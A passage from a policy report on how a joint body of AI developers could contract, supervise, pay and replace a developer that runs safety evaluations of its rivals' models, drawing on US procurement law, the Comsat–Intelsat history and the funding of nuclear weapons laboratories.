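The board can also address biased ground rules with the federal remedy of limiting a contractor's later work. The FAR requires such a limit to end on a specific date or at an identifiable event. The operating contract could bar anyone from scoring A's models on a test A wrote until another organisation has replaced the questions.

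Separating staff and data is the remedy A is most likely to offer. Under the 2025 proposal, such a firewall may include separate premises, restricted computer access, independent pay arrangements and confidentiality agreements. These measures make it harder for B's secrets to reach A's product teams, but the test staff still work for A and know which results it would prefer.

GAO has repeatedly distinguished unequal access to information, which a firewall can address, from impaired objectivity, which a firewall may not resolve. In *Aetna Government Health Plans, Inc.; Foundation Health Federal Services, Inc.* (1995), the conflict came from an affiliation between two private firms, one of which helped evaluate proposals for a military health contract. The firms had cut off communication, and the evaluating staff had no direct financial interest in the outcome. GAO found that this did not adequately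 mitigate the conflict and recommended ending the winner's contract. In a later dispute, according to Inside Government Contracts, GAO observed that an agency's firewall appeared to address unequal access, but the complaint was about impaired objectivity. The 2025 proposal likewise advised officials not to accept a firewall as the only remedy where impaired objectivity posed a significant risk.

An operator can also promise a firewall and never put it in place. PubKGroup's *Protester Claimed Another Offeror Had an Impaired Objectivity OCI* covers a 2025 case that turned on an agency's own checks. PubKGroup also reports on a case without such checks, in which Deloitte would in effect have been recommending its own products and GAO found nothing in the record to show that the promised firewall existed. A board should therefore ask for access logs and a list of named staff before the first model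 arrives. Missing logs, unexplained access by a product engineer or an unreported staff move would all suggest that the separation is failing.

A second evaluator can address the weakness that firewalls leave, because someone without A's interests checks the result. In the 2025 case, Lockheed Martin complained about another bidder's conflict, and the agency conceded that some of the bidder's activities might impair its objectivity. GAO still accepted that the agency's own later review mitigated the problem. A joint body can rely on that precedent only if its reviewers can overrule A, which would be difficult for a board without technical staff.

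Reruns still cannot show what A never tried. The second evaluator also needs money that A does not control. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would select and pay assessors and rotate them after a set period. Each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was about $10 million to $50 million at the time of the proposal. A joint body could use its members' contributions in the same way. If the second evaluator never disagrees with A, the board should find out whether that evaluator sees the raw logs or only A's draft report.

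The last remedy is disclosure, which takes little effort but doesn't prevent much. It allows rivals and the public to discount A's findings, and it stops A from claiming later that it did not recognise a conflict. The 2025 proposal would have required bidders to disclose relevant interests that were current, planned or held in the previous 12 months, and to report changes within five days until the contract was awarded. A joint body needs this duty to last throughout the contract.

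The board must also check what A discloses. In the Aetna case, the agency relied on the two affiliated firms' own document, which understated the conflict. GAO criticised the agency for making no independent effort to gather the facts. Disclosure has failed if the board first learns of a new A product or partnership from the press.

These measures will leave some risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. The 2025 proposal would have let contracting officers accept a manageable risk of impaired objectivity, but required a waiver from the head of the agency to accept a risk of unfair competitive advantage. A joint body should do roughly the reverse. B, C, D and E can decide for themselves whether to risk showing A their secrets, but they cannot accept the risk of a biased safety test on behalf of the public, which has no seat on the board. An outside overseer should have to approve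 that decision.

### A rival's model arrives two months early

Suppose Company B plans to release a model on 1 May and delivers it to Company A for cyber tests on 1 March. Company A plans to release its own next model in June.

Before the delivery, A and B sign a direct agreement that A will protect B's information and use it only for the tests. The FAR requires similar agreements from contractors that see other companies' secrets while advising an agency, and it requires the contracting officer to obtain copies. The board likewise obtains a copy of A and B's agreement. It also asks A to deposit its planned release date and main product features with a neutral lawyer, so that A's later behaviour can be compared with those plans.

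In March, A's team finds that B's model completes 13 of 20 break-ins. A sends the raw results to the board and B at the same time, and a non-profit evaluator repeats five of the tasks. It confirms four and finds that the fifth succeeded only because A's team had accidentally left a password in the test files. B gets the count corrected to 12. It hardly matters whether the error was careless or malicious, because B had the motive and the evidence to challenge it.

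In April, A moves its launch from June to 24 April, a week before B's. The lodged plan shows that the date changed, but not why. A might have learned from its test team that B's model was strong, or it might have finished early. The access logs show no contact between the test team and the product managers, which is reassuring, but they would not record a hallway conversation. B has lost its head start and cannot prove that A did anything wrong.

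The board could reduce this danger by shortening the period. Under the 30-day limit in Hassabis's proposal, B would deliver the model on 1 April, and A would have half as long to react. But twenty business days of testing would barely fit, leaving almost no time to correct mistakes. Letting another evaluator run the most revealing tests, or letting B refuse A as its tester, would protect B better.

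### Testing the arrangement against the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On 18 September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about embedded evaluators. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people who run or work for evaluation organisations. All signed in a personal capacity. The letter sets five minimum conditions:

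1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier companies should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
2. Developers should use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them publicise their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings, subject only to limited and temporary redaction.
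4. Developers should not be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, including by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of a developer's own highly privileged staff, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

A developer that acts as operator fails the first condition. Because A is a frontier company, no contract term can make its evaluation team independent of a frontier company. A separate subsidiary would also fail, because A would own it.

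The remaining conditions depend more on drafting. The board can hire additional evaluators, limit redactions and keep A's pay independent of its findings. Protection from retaliation would have to cover A's own test staff, who may need to report something unflattering about their employer. The fifth condition, access, is the most awkward. B might give a non-profit the same access its senior engineers have, but giving A that access would expose far more than an ordinary test does and increase the damage that A's failure on the first condition can do.

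The letter addresses evaluators embedded in a single company, so its conditions do not fully apply to a joint body. Read strictly, the first condition would also rule out a laboratory owned by the joint body, since five frontier companies govern that body. An outside non-profit under contract would come closer to meeting it, though its customer would still be a board of developers. Some signatories work for organisations that could win the contracts A would lose, so their argument needs careful scrutiny. But the FAR reflects a similar concern about companies that judge their competitors, and it was not written to serve evaluators' business interests.

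### Would exclusion and independent reruns be enough?

A's supporters can reasonably reply that, although A is not independent, the board needs reliable results and can get them by excluding A from tests of its own models and having others repeat its tests of everyone else's. The FAR forbids hiring a company to evaluate its own or a competitor's offers only if this is done "without proper safeguards". AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that laboratory staff are well suited to evaluating models.

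This reply works for cyber tests that another team can repeat, since B can also contest a result that looks too harsh. If B agrees to let A see the model, the board has a fairly good case for using A's skill. The reply is much weaker for tests of deceptive behaviour, where a poor test is hard to detect, and for any task where A judges whether a model is safe to release.

Even for the cyber tests, excluding A from testing its own models works only if the board has another evaluator good enough to test them. If it does, the board needs A only for extra capacity, and should first find out what expanding that evaluator would cost. If it doesn't, A's models won't be credibly tested, while A continues to test everyone else's.

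## Giving the board power to direct and replace the operator

A board that hires Company A despite its conflicts of interest must be able to tell A what to do and, if necessary, replace it. The operating contract should specify which decisions stay with the board. Otherwise A will make many of them in the course of its work, perhaps without meaning to.

### Seven decisions for the board

| Decision | What the board should approve | How A could end up deciding anyway |
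|---|---|---|
| Work plan | Which models and dangers A tests, and by when | A says that only its own draft is feasible |
| Test thresholds | The result at which a model needs extra safeguards | A proposes a threshold with each test, and nobody suggests another |
| Senior appointments | The head of testing and the person in charge of rivals' models | A offers one candidate, who is already doing the job |
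| Publication | What the joint body releases, to whom and when | A delivers its report the night before the deadline |
| Budget | Spending on each type of test, and any large overrun | A gives the board a single total |
| Subcontracting | Every outside firm that will handle a model or a held-out test | A signs first and asks afterwards |
| Removal | Renewal, suspension and dismissal | Nobody else can do the work |

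The board should not have the power to change a result, because five developers who could edit one another's findings would be at least as worrying as A. It may tell A to repeat a test, giving its reasons in writing.

The board also has to act quickly. If developers hand over their models up to 30 days before release, as Hassabis proposed, a board that meets four times a year will miss most of the important decisions. The board can authorise its own senior technical officer to stop a test or approve an urgent expense, and then confirm or reverse the officer's decision within a week.

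### Losing a power without giving it up

Suppose Company C's director asks for a new cyber test that gives a model several days, instead of a few hours, to work through a network. A replies that the test would take 14 weeks and cost $3 million, and that its existing tests cover the danger. A competent outsider could build it in five weeks for $800,000, but the directors don't know that. C's engineers suspect it, but the other members discount their opinion because C's next model is weak at this kind of task and would look safer than rival models.

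The board therefore keeps A's plan. The minutes will show that the board used its power over the work plan, although in practice A made the decision. A may even have believed its own estimate. After a year or two of this, directors tend to stop asking. They may also come to fear a change of operator, because they have only seen the tests work with A in charge.

The remedy is a small technical staff that the joint body employs and the board directs. Six people might be enough, provided that they can do four things without A's permission:

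- read the raw logs and enter the test systems;
- estimate the time and cost of anything in the work plan;
- rerun a sample of tests on other machines;
- keep a current copy of the code, procedures and records.

In C's case, they would have given the directors a second estimate before the vote.

A staff of six can't check everything a developer's laboratory does. They could also give A instructions that conflict with the board's. The contract can prevent this by letting only the head of the staff instruct A, in writing and within decisions the board has already made. The staff's small size matters less than it seems, because they only need to know enough to notice a bad estimate and describe the job to another bidder, and they can do that without being better at testing than A.

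### Who can block a removal

So far each of the five members has had one director and one vote. A joint body might instead weight votes by what each member pays. Suppose A holds 30% of the votes, B 25%, C 20%, D 15% and E 10%, and removing the operator requires two thirds of the votes.

If A votes, its opponents need 66.7 of the 100 points. A will presumably vote to keep its contract, leaving the other four with 70 points, so any one of them can block the motion by siding with A. Even if only E, the smallest, does so, the remaining three have 60 points and the motion fails.

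If A recuses itself and its 30 points no longer count toward the total, the threshold becomes two thirds of 70, or 46.7 points.

| Member that opposes removal | Points in favour | If A votes against (66.7 needed) | If A is recused (46.7 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (25) | 20 + 15 + 10 = 45 | Fails | Fails |
| C (20) | 25 + 15 + 10 = 50 | Fails | Passes |
| D (15) | 25 + 20 + 10 = 55 | Fails | Passes |
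| E (10) | 25 + 20 + 15 = 60 | Fails | Passes |

Only B can now block the removal alone. Any two members can still block it together, since even opposition from D and E would leave only 45 points in favour.

This depends on how the members word the recusal clause. If the clause only bars A from voting, and the threshold stays at two thirds of all votes, the others still need 66.7 of their 70 points and E keeps its veto. The clause should take A's points out of both the total and the quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid meeting). If A's points still count toward the quorum, A may be able to prevent a vote by staying away.

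B may also have an interest in the result if it hopes to take over the contract. If A and B are recused, 45 points remain and removal needs 30. C could then block removal alone, because D and E have only 25 points between them, but D could not, because C and E have exactly the 30 needed.

A should also withdraw from decisions on renewing its contract, its pay, the findings on its own models and the budget of the technical staff who check its work. Its director should leave the room and not receive the papers on these decisions, because a director who hears the discussion and then abstains still learns which members A needs to please.

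### How Comsat came to run Intelsat

In the 1960s one US company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), held most of the votes in the international organisation Intelsat and also managed its technical work. Comsat was set up under a 1962 act of Congress to build a global satellite network with other countries. It was a private company, although the US president appointed three of its 15 directors. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) treats Intelsat's history as a possible guide for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

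Comsat strongly influenced its own appointment. According to *International Satellite Communications and the Law*, it was the dominant participant in the long negotiations and at the July 1964 conference. The interim agreements that followed in August set up Intelsat, a consortium whose members owned the satellites in proportion to their contributions.

Each member had a quota, which fixed both its share of the costs and its votes on the governing committee. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gives Comsat, which represented the United States, a quota of 61.0. Britain had 8.4, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each. MacAskill and Hadshar put the US share at 60.1, but the 19 quotas add up to 100 only with the annex's figure. Later members could take at most 17% together,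 which would still have left Comsat with just over half.

Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so Comsat could win them alone. Decisions on fourteen subjects, including budgets, large contracts and Comsat's own pay as manager, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in total. Comsat needed some allies on these subjects, but its partners could pass nothing without it. The other 18 members had only 39 votes between them, too few for the quorum of 69.5 required for a valid meeting.

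The partners' power to refuse was limited too. The European members had 30.5 votes and could block a decision on any of the 14 subjects if they voted together. But for some decisions about the early satellites, the margin fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5 after 60 days without agreement. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that Australia, Canada and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them, so Europe could not block those decisions indefinitely.

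As manager, Comsat worked under the committee's general policies and specific decisions. It drafted the annual programme and budget, recommended which satellites to build, chose most of the contractors and signed the contracts in its own name. Members paid their contributions to Comsat. The committee had to approve contracts above $500,000, any representative could demand information, and members could inspect the accounts. Members could also nominate technicians to help assess designs, but the committee could choose only people Comsat agreed to. A joint body should not give A a similar veto over the staff who check A's work.

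The interim agreement named Comsat as manager and included no procedure for replacing it. The target date for replacing the agreement with permanent arrangements was 1 January 1970, but the agreement stayed in force until its successor was ready.

### What the partners objected to

European governments had disliked the plan from the start because they feared a Comsat monopoly and wanted their own industries to share in the development work. They had proposed a general conference and a management board, with one vote for each member in both. The interim rules favoured spreading contracts among members' countries when bids were equally good, but in proportion to the quotas, which gave US firms the largest claim.

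According to MacAskill and Hadshar, the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. They signed anyway because everyone expected the US lead to shrink, which made a promise to renegotiate later worth having.

Comsat managed the network well. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent. The committee made most of its decisions unanimously, though members who know they will lose have little reason to force a vote. The partners still complained that they could not overrule Comsat.

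In October 1967 the United States proposed permanent arrangements that would have kept a single manager. The proposal, reproduced in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, would have capped any member's vote on the governing body at 50% and required a two-thirds vote for substantive decisions. A new assembly of all members would have approved or rejected any recommendation to change the manager. Approval would have required a majority of members that together held two thirds of the investment.

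This would have let the partners remove Comsat only if the United States agreed, because any member with more than a third of the votes and of the investment could have stopped a removal at both stages, and the United States then had more than half. When a prospective operator offers a removal clause, a joint body should check whether any single member could block a removal.

### The permanent agreement and the staged handover

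Negotiations began in February 1969 and took more than two years. A compromise from Japan and Australia became the basis of the text, which opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect on 12 February 1973. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), no member of the new board could cast more than 40% of the votes. The board divided any excess equally among the other members.

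The cap alone would not have removed the US veto, because the remaining 60% is still less than two thirds. The agreement therefore also let a proposal pass with the support of all but three board members, whatever their voting weight. On a board of 20, any 17 could outvote the largest member. A five-member joint body could adapt this rule by letting any three of the four members other than A approve a removal. In the voting example, C, D and E could then remove A over B's objection, even though they hold only 45 of the 70 points.

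Comsat lost its position in stages:

1. From February 1973 it carried on under its old terms, giving up each function when the board judged Intelsat's own staff ready to take it on.
2. A secretary general took over the accounts, payments and budget preparation, and reported to the board on Comsat's performance. Comsat kept the technical and operational work under a new contract.
3. By the end of 1976 a director general was due to take office, with authority to supervise Comsat.
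4. The contract ended six years after the agreement took effect, in early 1979.

During the second stage, the secretary general could employ a few technical specialists and watch Comsat negotiate large contracts, but he could not take part in the negotiations and had no authority over Comsat. This gave the board its own account of Comsat's work without creating a second chain of command. A joint body's technical staff would need more than this, because someone who only watches the operator run a test cannot tell what the operator has left out.

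Comsat could still work for Intelsat after 1979. The 1971 agreement required the director general to contract out technical work as far as practicable, and most purchases had to go to open international tender. An operator may be less resistant to losing control if it can still do some of the work.

The interim arrangement lasted three years longer than planned, and Comsat was manager for about 15 years in total. The partners eventually got control, but members of an evaluation body could not wait that long.

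### Where a satellite network differs

A board can learn more from Comsat's history about votes and handovers than about bias. Users notice when a satellite fails, but the other members may not notice if A is lenient towards its own model. Comsat's partners were also mostly telephone and postal authorities that used the network, not companies releasing competing products that Comsat had to examine first.

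Intelsat could make its transfer slowly because satellites and control centres last for years. Cyber tests may be out of date after one or two new generations of models, so a six-year handover would outlast most of them.

Bargaining power could also shift the other way. Comsat's partners could wait because they expected the US lead to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence over AGI if its lead is growing. A might likewise become less willing to give up influence if it gains experience and standing from the operating contract itself. B, C, D and E should therefore settle the exit terms before A starts work, while they can still refuse to hand over their models.

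A later proposal based on Intelsat avoids one of the problems by giving the contractor no vote. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author presents as work in progress, proposes that governments hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI. Companies could own shares in the project, but only countries could vote. A joint body of governments could easily adopt this rule. A body whose members are all developers could instead suspend the operator's vote for the length of the contract.

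However, a powerful board member can still protect a contractor that has no vote. The United States would hold 52% of the votes in that plan, and most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as how to align the models, whether to release them and how to deploy them, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The plan's examples don't include changing the contractor, so the United States might be able to keep one that every other member wanted to replace. A joint body should list removal among its major decisions and consider recusing the operator's home government.

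### Length and renewal

Two years is a reasonable term for an evaluation contract. It gives A time to hire people and build tests without binding the board to a mistake for long. A shorter term would leave A worrying about renewal almost from the start.

The contract should then end unless the board votes to renew it. This rule matters most when the board cannot agree. Suppose that, with A recused, renewal needs more than half of the 70 remaining points. B and E vote for it, C and D vote against, and each side has 35. A's contract would then end, whereas automatic renewal would keep A in place and give it a reason to keep the board divided.

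A firm end date can leave the joint body without an operator, which would suit any member that wanted fewer tests. The contract should therefore allow one extension of up to six months, on the same terms, to finish work in progress. Allowing a second would repeat the mistake of 1964, when the interim arrangement had no end date of its own.

The board also has to start early. The 1971 agreement required a study of permanent management to begin within a year, with reports from at least three consultants, a recommendation within four years and a decision within five. A two-year contract might follow the same steps on a shorter timetable:

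- **month 6:** the technical staff estimate the cost of replacing A;
- **month 12:** the board invites offers, including one from A;
- **month 15:** the board chooses, with A recused;
- **months 18 to 24:** any successor runs the same tests alongside A.

### Dismissal with and without fault

The contract should define serious fault narrowly. It would include falsifying or withholding results, using a rival's secrets, hiding a conflict of interest, and denying the technical staff access to the logs. A majority of the unconflicted votes should be enough to suspend A immediately and cut off its access to rivals' models.

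A may dispute the charge. Intelsat's agreement sent disputes with Comsat to international arbitration, and a joint body could do the same. But the arbitrators should decide only what the two sides owe each other. If they could also put A back in charge, or if the suspension had to wait for their ruling, A might keep its rivals' unreleased models throughout a long case.

The power to dismiss A without showing fault is just as important, as the Comsat case suggests. A might be competent and honest, yet lose its rivals' confidence after a merger. It would also be very difficult to prove that A had done weak elicitation on its own model. A board that can dismiss A only for proven misconduct will keep it in many situations where it should be replaced. The 1971 agreement listed terms that Comsat's contract had to include, and early dismissal was not among them. Replacing Comsat therefore depended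 on the contract's fixed end date, which took six years to arrive.

A's best objection is that its rivals could abuse this power. B could threaten to vote for dismissal unless A softened a report on B's model. That risk is a good reason to require a two-thirds vote and six months' notice for dismissal without fault. The board should also let A finish any evaluation it has started and should send its reasons for the dismissal to an outside overseer. B could still make a private threat, but these terms would make it harder to carry out quickly. A should recover the costs it can document, although the rest of its pay is a separate question.

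A might also leave the joint body. Intelsat's members could leave on three months' notice, which is reasonable for an ordinary member but dangerous for one that is also the operator. The operating contract should require A to complete the handover even if it leaves.

### Handing over people, tests and records

The board cannot make A's engineers work for a successor operator. It can have A promise not to enforce any contract term that stops them from doing so, and to keep a few named specialists available for three months. Some engineers will stay with A anyway, perhaps because they own shares in it, so the joint body should rely on written procedures and treat any staff who transfer as a bonus.

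A should give the technical staff copies of its code, logs and instructions every week while it is still working, because an operator that has just lost its contract has little reason to write good notes. The staff can check that the copies are complete by asking another evaluator to repeat an old test using only them and no help from A.

Leases, software licences and agreements with subcontractors should be in the joint body's name. Comsat signed the early contracts in its own name, which would have complicated any attempt to replace it. The permanent agreement made Intelsat a legal person that owned its property, and under that agreement Comsat signed contracts on Intelsat's behalf.

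Intelsat's sequence is sensible for an orderly handover. The joint body takes over the money and records first, then the tests that others can easily repeat, and finally the difficult ones. If the board dismisses A for fault, A must lose access to its rivals' models first. In both cases A returns or destroys everything that belongs to its rivals, and the board retires the held-out tests A has handled, whoever owns them.

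Replacing the operator requires another organisation that is ready to take over. A standby operator is an organisation that the board pays to stay in practice, ideally one with no frontier model of its own. The second evaluator that repeats A's tests could fill this role. In normal times it might run a tenth of all tests on its own computers, and once a year carry out a full evaluation without A's help. It could not immediately replace A's whole laboratory, so the board should decide in advance which tests the standby would run first, beginning with those for the most serious dangers.

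### Signs of dependence

A board can become dependent on A while every clause in the contract still looks sound. It should worry if:

- nobody on the board or its staff can say what a replacement would cost or how long it would take;
- the board has not rejected or substantially changed a work plan for a year;
- the technical staff learn about failed tests from A's summaries and not from the logs;
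- the standby operator has never completed an evaluation alone;
- directors discuss renewal before they have seen a review of A's work;
- members put up with behaviour from A that they would not accept from another contractor.

Being unable to price a replacement is the most serious of these, because the board then cannot credibly threaten to leave. The board can check for this before it signs by asking two other organisations what they would charge to take over after a year and what they would need from A to do so. If neither can give a figure, the board should give A less of the work until one of them can.

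## Paying the operator

The members have to decide how to fund the joint body and on what terms to pay Company A. These are separate choices, since either equal dues or a government grant could fund a contract with or without a bonus. The payment terms affect A's work more directly, because A's managers will compare what the contract pays with what their own products earn.

### Five ways to pay

Say A expects to spend $40 million a year on staff, computers and premises for the joint body. The simplest contract repays those costs without a fee. A can't profit by running up the bill, but it has no reason to save money, and it loses whatever its engineers would have earned for it elsewhere. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee in the year to September 2026. This average overstates what one more engineer brings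 in, but a developer that gets back only salaries may well lend the joint body the people it can most easily spare.

A could also profit from how it assigns computing costs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic pays significantly more for computing power under short-term agreements than under multi-year ones. An operator with both kinds of agreement could charge the joint body for the more expensive computing power and keep the cheaper computing power for its own models. The contract should set one price, based on A's average cost, and let an outside accountant check it.

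A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract covers A's costs and adds an agreed sum, perhaps $3 million, whether the costs are $35 million or $45 million. The fee makes the work more attractive without rewarding waste. But A earns the same fee however careful its work is, so the board has to rely on supervision and its power not to renew. The board should never set the fee as a percentage of actual costs, because A would then earn more by spending more.

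With a performance fee, the board repays the operator's costs, scores its work and pays a larger fee for a higher score. The fee at risk is the part the operator loses if it performs badly. The operator will focus on whatever the board scores, so the fee helps only if the board scores the right things. Directors whose own models are due for testing may also give the operator a low score to punish it for an unwelcome report.

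The board could instead pay a price per test, say $400,000 for each completed evaluation, whatever it costs A. A keeps what it saves, so it will work quickly. It can also save money by giving a model two attempts at each simulated break-in instead of ten, and the report will look much the same.

Finally, A can supply engineers and computing power in place of some of its dues. This suits a new body with little cash. But A chooses what to offer and sets its value, so if it claims $20 million for computing power that cost it $10 million, it pays only half of the $20 million in dues. The board also can't use A's computing power to pay a second evaluator. It should accept work in kind only at an independently checked price, and only for things it would otherwise have bought.

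### Rewarding what the board can count

Performance fees and prices per test both depend on a measure of output, and the number of completed tests is the obvious choice. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the danger in a 1991 model of a worker who does several tasks for one employer. The employer can't see how much effort goes into each task and has only imperfect measures of the results. It pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured output. The worker puts effort into each task until the pay for a little more would only just make up for the extra work.

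If the employer can't measure one of the two tasks at all, it can't pay for that task by results. The worker then does only as much of it as they would out of interest, pride or concern for their reputation. When the tasks compete for the same time, raising the rate for the measured one draws effort away from the other.

The board of an evaluation laboratory can count routine tests, but it can't easily judge a search for faults that nobody has yet thought to test for, because a search that finds nothing may have been thorough or cursory.

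Suppose A has 500 engineer-days a year for the joint body. A routine test takes five days, and open-ended searching finds one new fault every 25 days on average. The first day of either kind of work is worth $2,000 to A in reputation and interest, and each further day of the same kind is worth $4 less. Without a bonus, A divides the time equally, completing 50 tests and finding ten new faults.

The board then offers a bonus of $5,000 for each completed test, or $1,000 for each day of testing. A moves engineers from searching to testing until, bonus aside, the last day of searching is worth $1,000 more to it than the last day of testing. It ends up spending 375 days on testing and 125 on searching, and it completes 75 tests and finds five new faults. The board sees completed tests rise by half. Because it doesn't know how many faults there were to find, it may take the fall in new faults as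 good news. If the bonus were $10,000 a test, A would stop searching altogether.

Holmström and Milgrom also worked out the best rate for the measured task when the employer can't measure the other. It is proportional to

B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and k is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. The rate shrinks further if the measure is unreliable or the worker dislikes risk. In the example k is 1, because every day of testing takes a day from searching. If the members value a day of searching more than a day of routine tests, the formula gives a rate below zero, so A should get no bonus for tests.

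Paying A for each fault it reports would not solve this. A would gain by exaggerating faults in rivals' models, and its payment would depend on its findings, which the AI Evaluator Forum's first condition forbids.

The model explains why an operator might neglect part of its work, but it assumes the worker cares only about effort and pay. Company A has another reason not to find a fault in its own AI model, because that could delay a product.

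### How large the fee would have to be

Anthropic's accounts give an idea of the amounts involved, and are used here only as an example of a large developer's revenue. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company became publicly traded on 19 November 2026. It had to publish its finances first.

Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in May, or about $3.9 billion a month. Suppose Company A has the same revenue and a $5 million fee at risk. If an honest report on A's new model delays the release by a month and costs A 1% of that month's revenue, A loses $39 million, about eight times the fee.

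The share prospectus allows a better estimate. Revenue for July to September was $16.96 billion, or $5.65 billion a month, which raises the loss to $57 million. A US prospectus must include audited annual accounts, but its quarterly figures are normally unaudited, so the most reliable figure is revenue for 2025. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts that at $4.59 billion. This is badly out of date, since Anthropic took in more than that in an average month of the third quarter, and using it would make the fee appear larger than the loss.

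| Revenue used | Assumed cost of the delay | Loss to A | Multiple of a $5 million fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 run rate | 1% of a month's revenue | $39 million | 8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1% of a month's revenue | $57 million | 11 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 5% of a month's revenue | $283 million | 57 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 0.1% of a month's revenue | $5.7 million | 1.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1%, counting only a 15% profit margin | $8.5 million | 1.7 |
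| Full year 2025 | 1% of a month's revenue | $3.8 million | 0.8 |

The weakest assumption is the 1%. A delay might only postpone sales, or it might cost far more if a rival launches first. At third-quarter revenue, the fee would outweigh the damage only if the delay cost less than 0.09% of one month's sales.

Nolan gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter as 15%, which would put the lost profit at $8.5 million. This is probably too low, because a developer that has already committed to buying computing power saves little when it sells less. Most of the lost revenue would therefore be lost profit.

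The table also assumes that the board always catches a dishonest report. If the board has a one-in-five chance of detecting weak elicitation, A's expected loss is $1 million, while it saves $57 million. For the expected loss to equal the saving, the fee at risk would have to be $283 million, seven times the cost of A's work in the example. One in five may be optimistic, because the logs show little about what A never tried. Putting $283 million at risk would also give A a very strong reason to please the directors who score its work.

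A could fairly answer that it has much more to lose than a fee. If it hides a danger and the model later does serious harm, A may face lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers, which could cost it far more than $57 million. This gives good reason to expect some honesty from a developer. But A would face the same risks if it tested its models in-house, without any joint body, so these risks aren't evidence that the fee improves anything.

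A fee does little against harshness toward rivals either. If a rival of Anthropic's size lost $57 million in sales through a month's delay and its four competitors shared those sales equally, A would gain about $14 million. That is nearly three times the fee, so A would gain more than it lost even if the board was certain to find out and withhold the fee. A's test staff may also own shares in A, whose value would be affected more by the launch of a new model than by any fee.

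The fee at risk is still useful for work in which A has no large interest of its own. A $5 million penalty could well persuade A's managers to deliver logs on time or fix a badly secured server. The board should not count on it to make A report more honestly on its own model.

### What Los Alamos and Sandia cost to run

The US government paid the operators of two nuclear weapons laboratories very differently. AT&T, which then dominated US telephone service, ran one of them, Sandia, from 1949 to 1993. President Truman asked it to do so as a service in the national interest, and it charged no fee and made no profit from the work (Furman 1988, *Contracting in the National Interest*).

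AT&T had other interests in the arrangement. According to Sandia Lab News (2019), the company's president, Leroy Wilson, told officials at a meeting on 30 May 1949 that he preferred to take neither fee nor profit. At the same meeting he raised his concerns about the antitrust suit then pending against AT&T's telephone group. The account does not show that he expected a favour in return, but the suit gave AT&T a reason to be useful to the government. AT&T also gained non-exclusive rights to technology developed at Sandia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T to Quit as Manager of Weapons Lab*.

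A developer that offers to run a joint body for free could gain more than AT&T did, because it would see rivals' models before release and help shape the tests its own products must pass. The board should ask any no-fee bidder what it expects to gain and limit those benefits in the contract.

The fee for running Los Alamos rose sharply when the government opened the contract to competition. The University of California had run the laboratory since 1943 without a rival bid, and by the end it could earn at most $8.7 million a year. After a series of safety and security problems, which closed much of the site for seven months in 2004, the Energy Department offered the next operator up to $79 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Next Los Alamos Lab Manager to Get Hefty Pay Hike* (2005) reports that officials wanted to attract the best people and resources. The new operator also had to accept more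 risk and set up its own pension plan.

The university won the contract as part of a consortium with Bechtel and two other companies. The annual fee then rose to about $60 million, according to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013). The fee at Lawrence Livermore, a sister laboratory whose contract changed in a similar way, was about $40 million. Sandia's fee had stayed near $25 million since Martin Marietta took over from AT&T in 1993.

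Some scientists feared that managers would chase the larger fees at the expense of research. Holmström and Milgrom's model gives that fear some support, because typically 10% or less of the performance fee depended on the quality of science and engineering. But the National Research Council's committee asked staff at all three laboratories for examples, received none, and concluded that it had no evidence of managers biasing the scientific work in pursuit of the fee. It also warned that the science could deteriorate if the fee became too high or if the scoring discouraged experiments and innovation.

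This finding is moderately reassuring, though it rests mostly on interviews rather than on measurements of research quality before and after the change. The fee was also small, at about 3.6% of what Los Alamos received from the Energy Department for work involving science and engineering. Government managers told the committee that the performance fee did not significantly motivate the laboratories. If so, the fee was too weak to distort the research, but it also bought the government little extra effort.

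The committee was more worried about supervision. Scientists and managers were spending their time getting approval to buy office supplies or take a computer off the premises. These problems existed at Sandia too, so the committee did not blame the new contracts at the other two laboratories. A joint body that distrusts A could easily make the same mistake by filling its scoring with small rules that are easy to check.

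When the government next sought an operator for Los Alamos, its draft terms offered a fee of up to $30 million a year. It raised the maximum to $50 million after companies objected, Exchange Monitor reports. In 2018 a non-profit team that again included the University of California won the contract. A university executive said that removing the profit-seeking mindset had been key to the university staying on the management team, according to Defense Daily's *Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win*. The executive represented a winning bidder, but the increase after companies objected suggests that the fee reflected what bidders would accept at least as much as what it would achieve.

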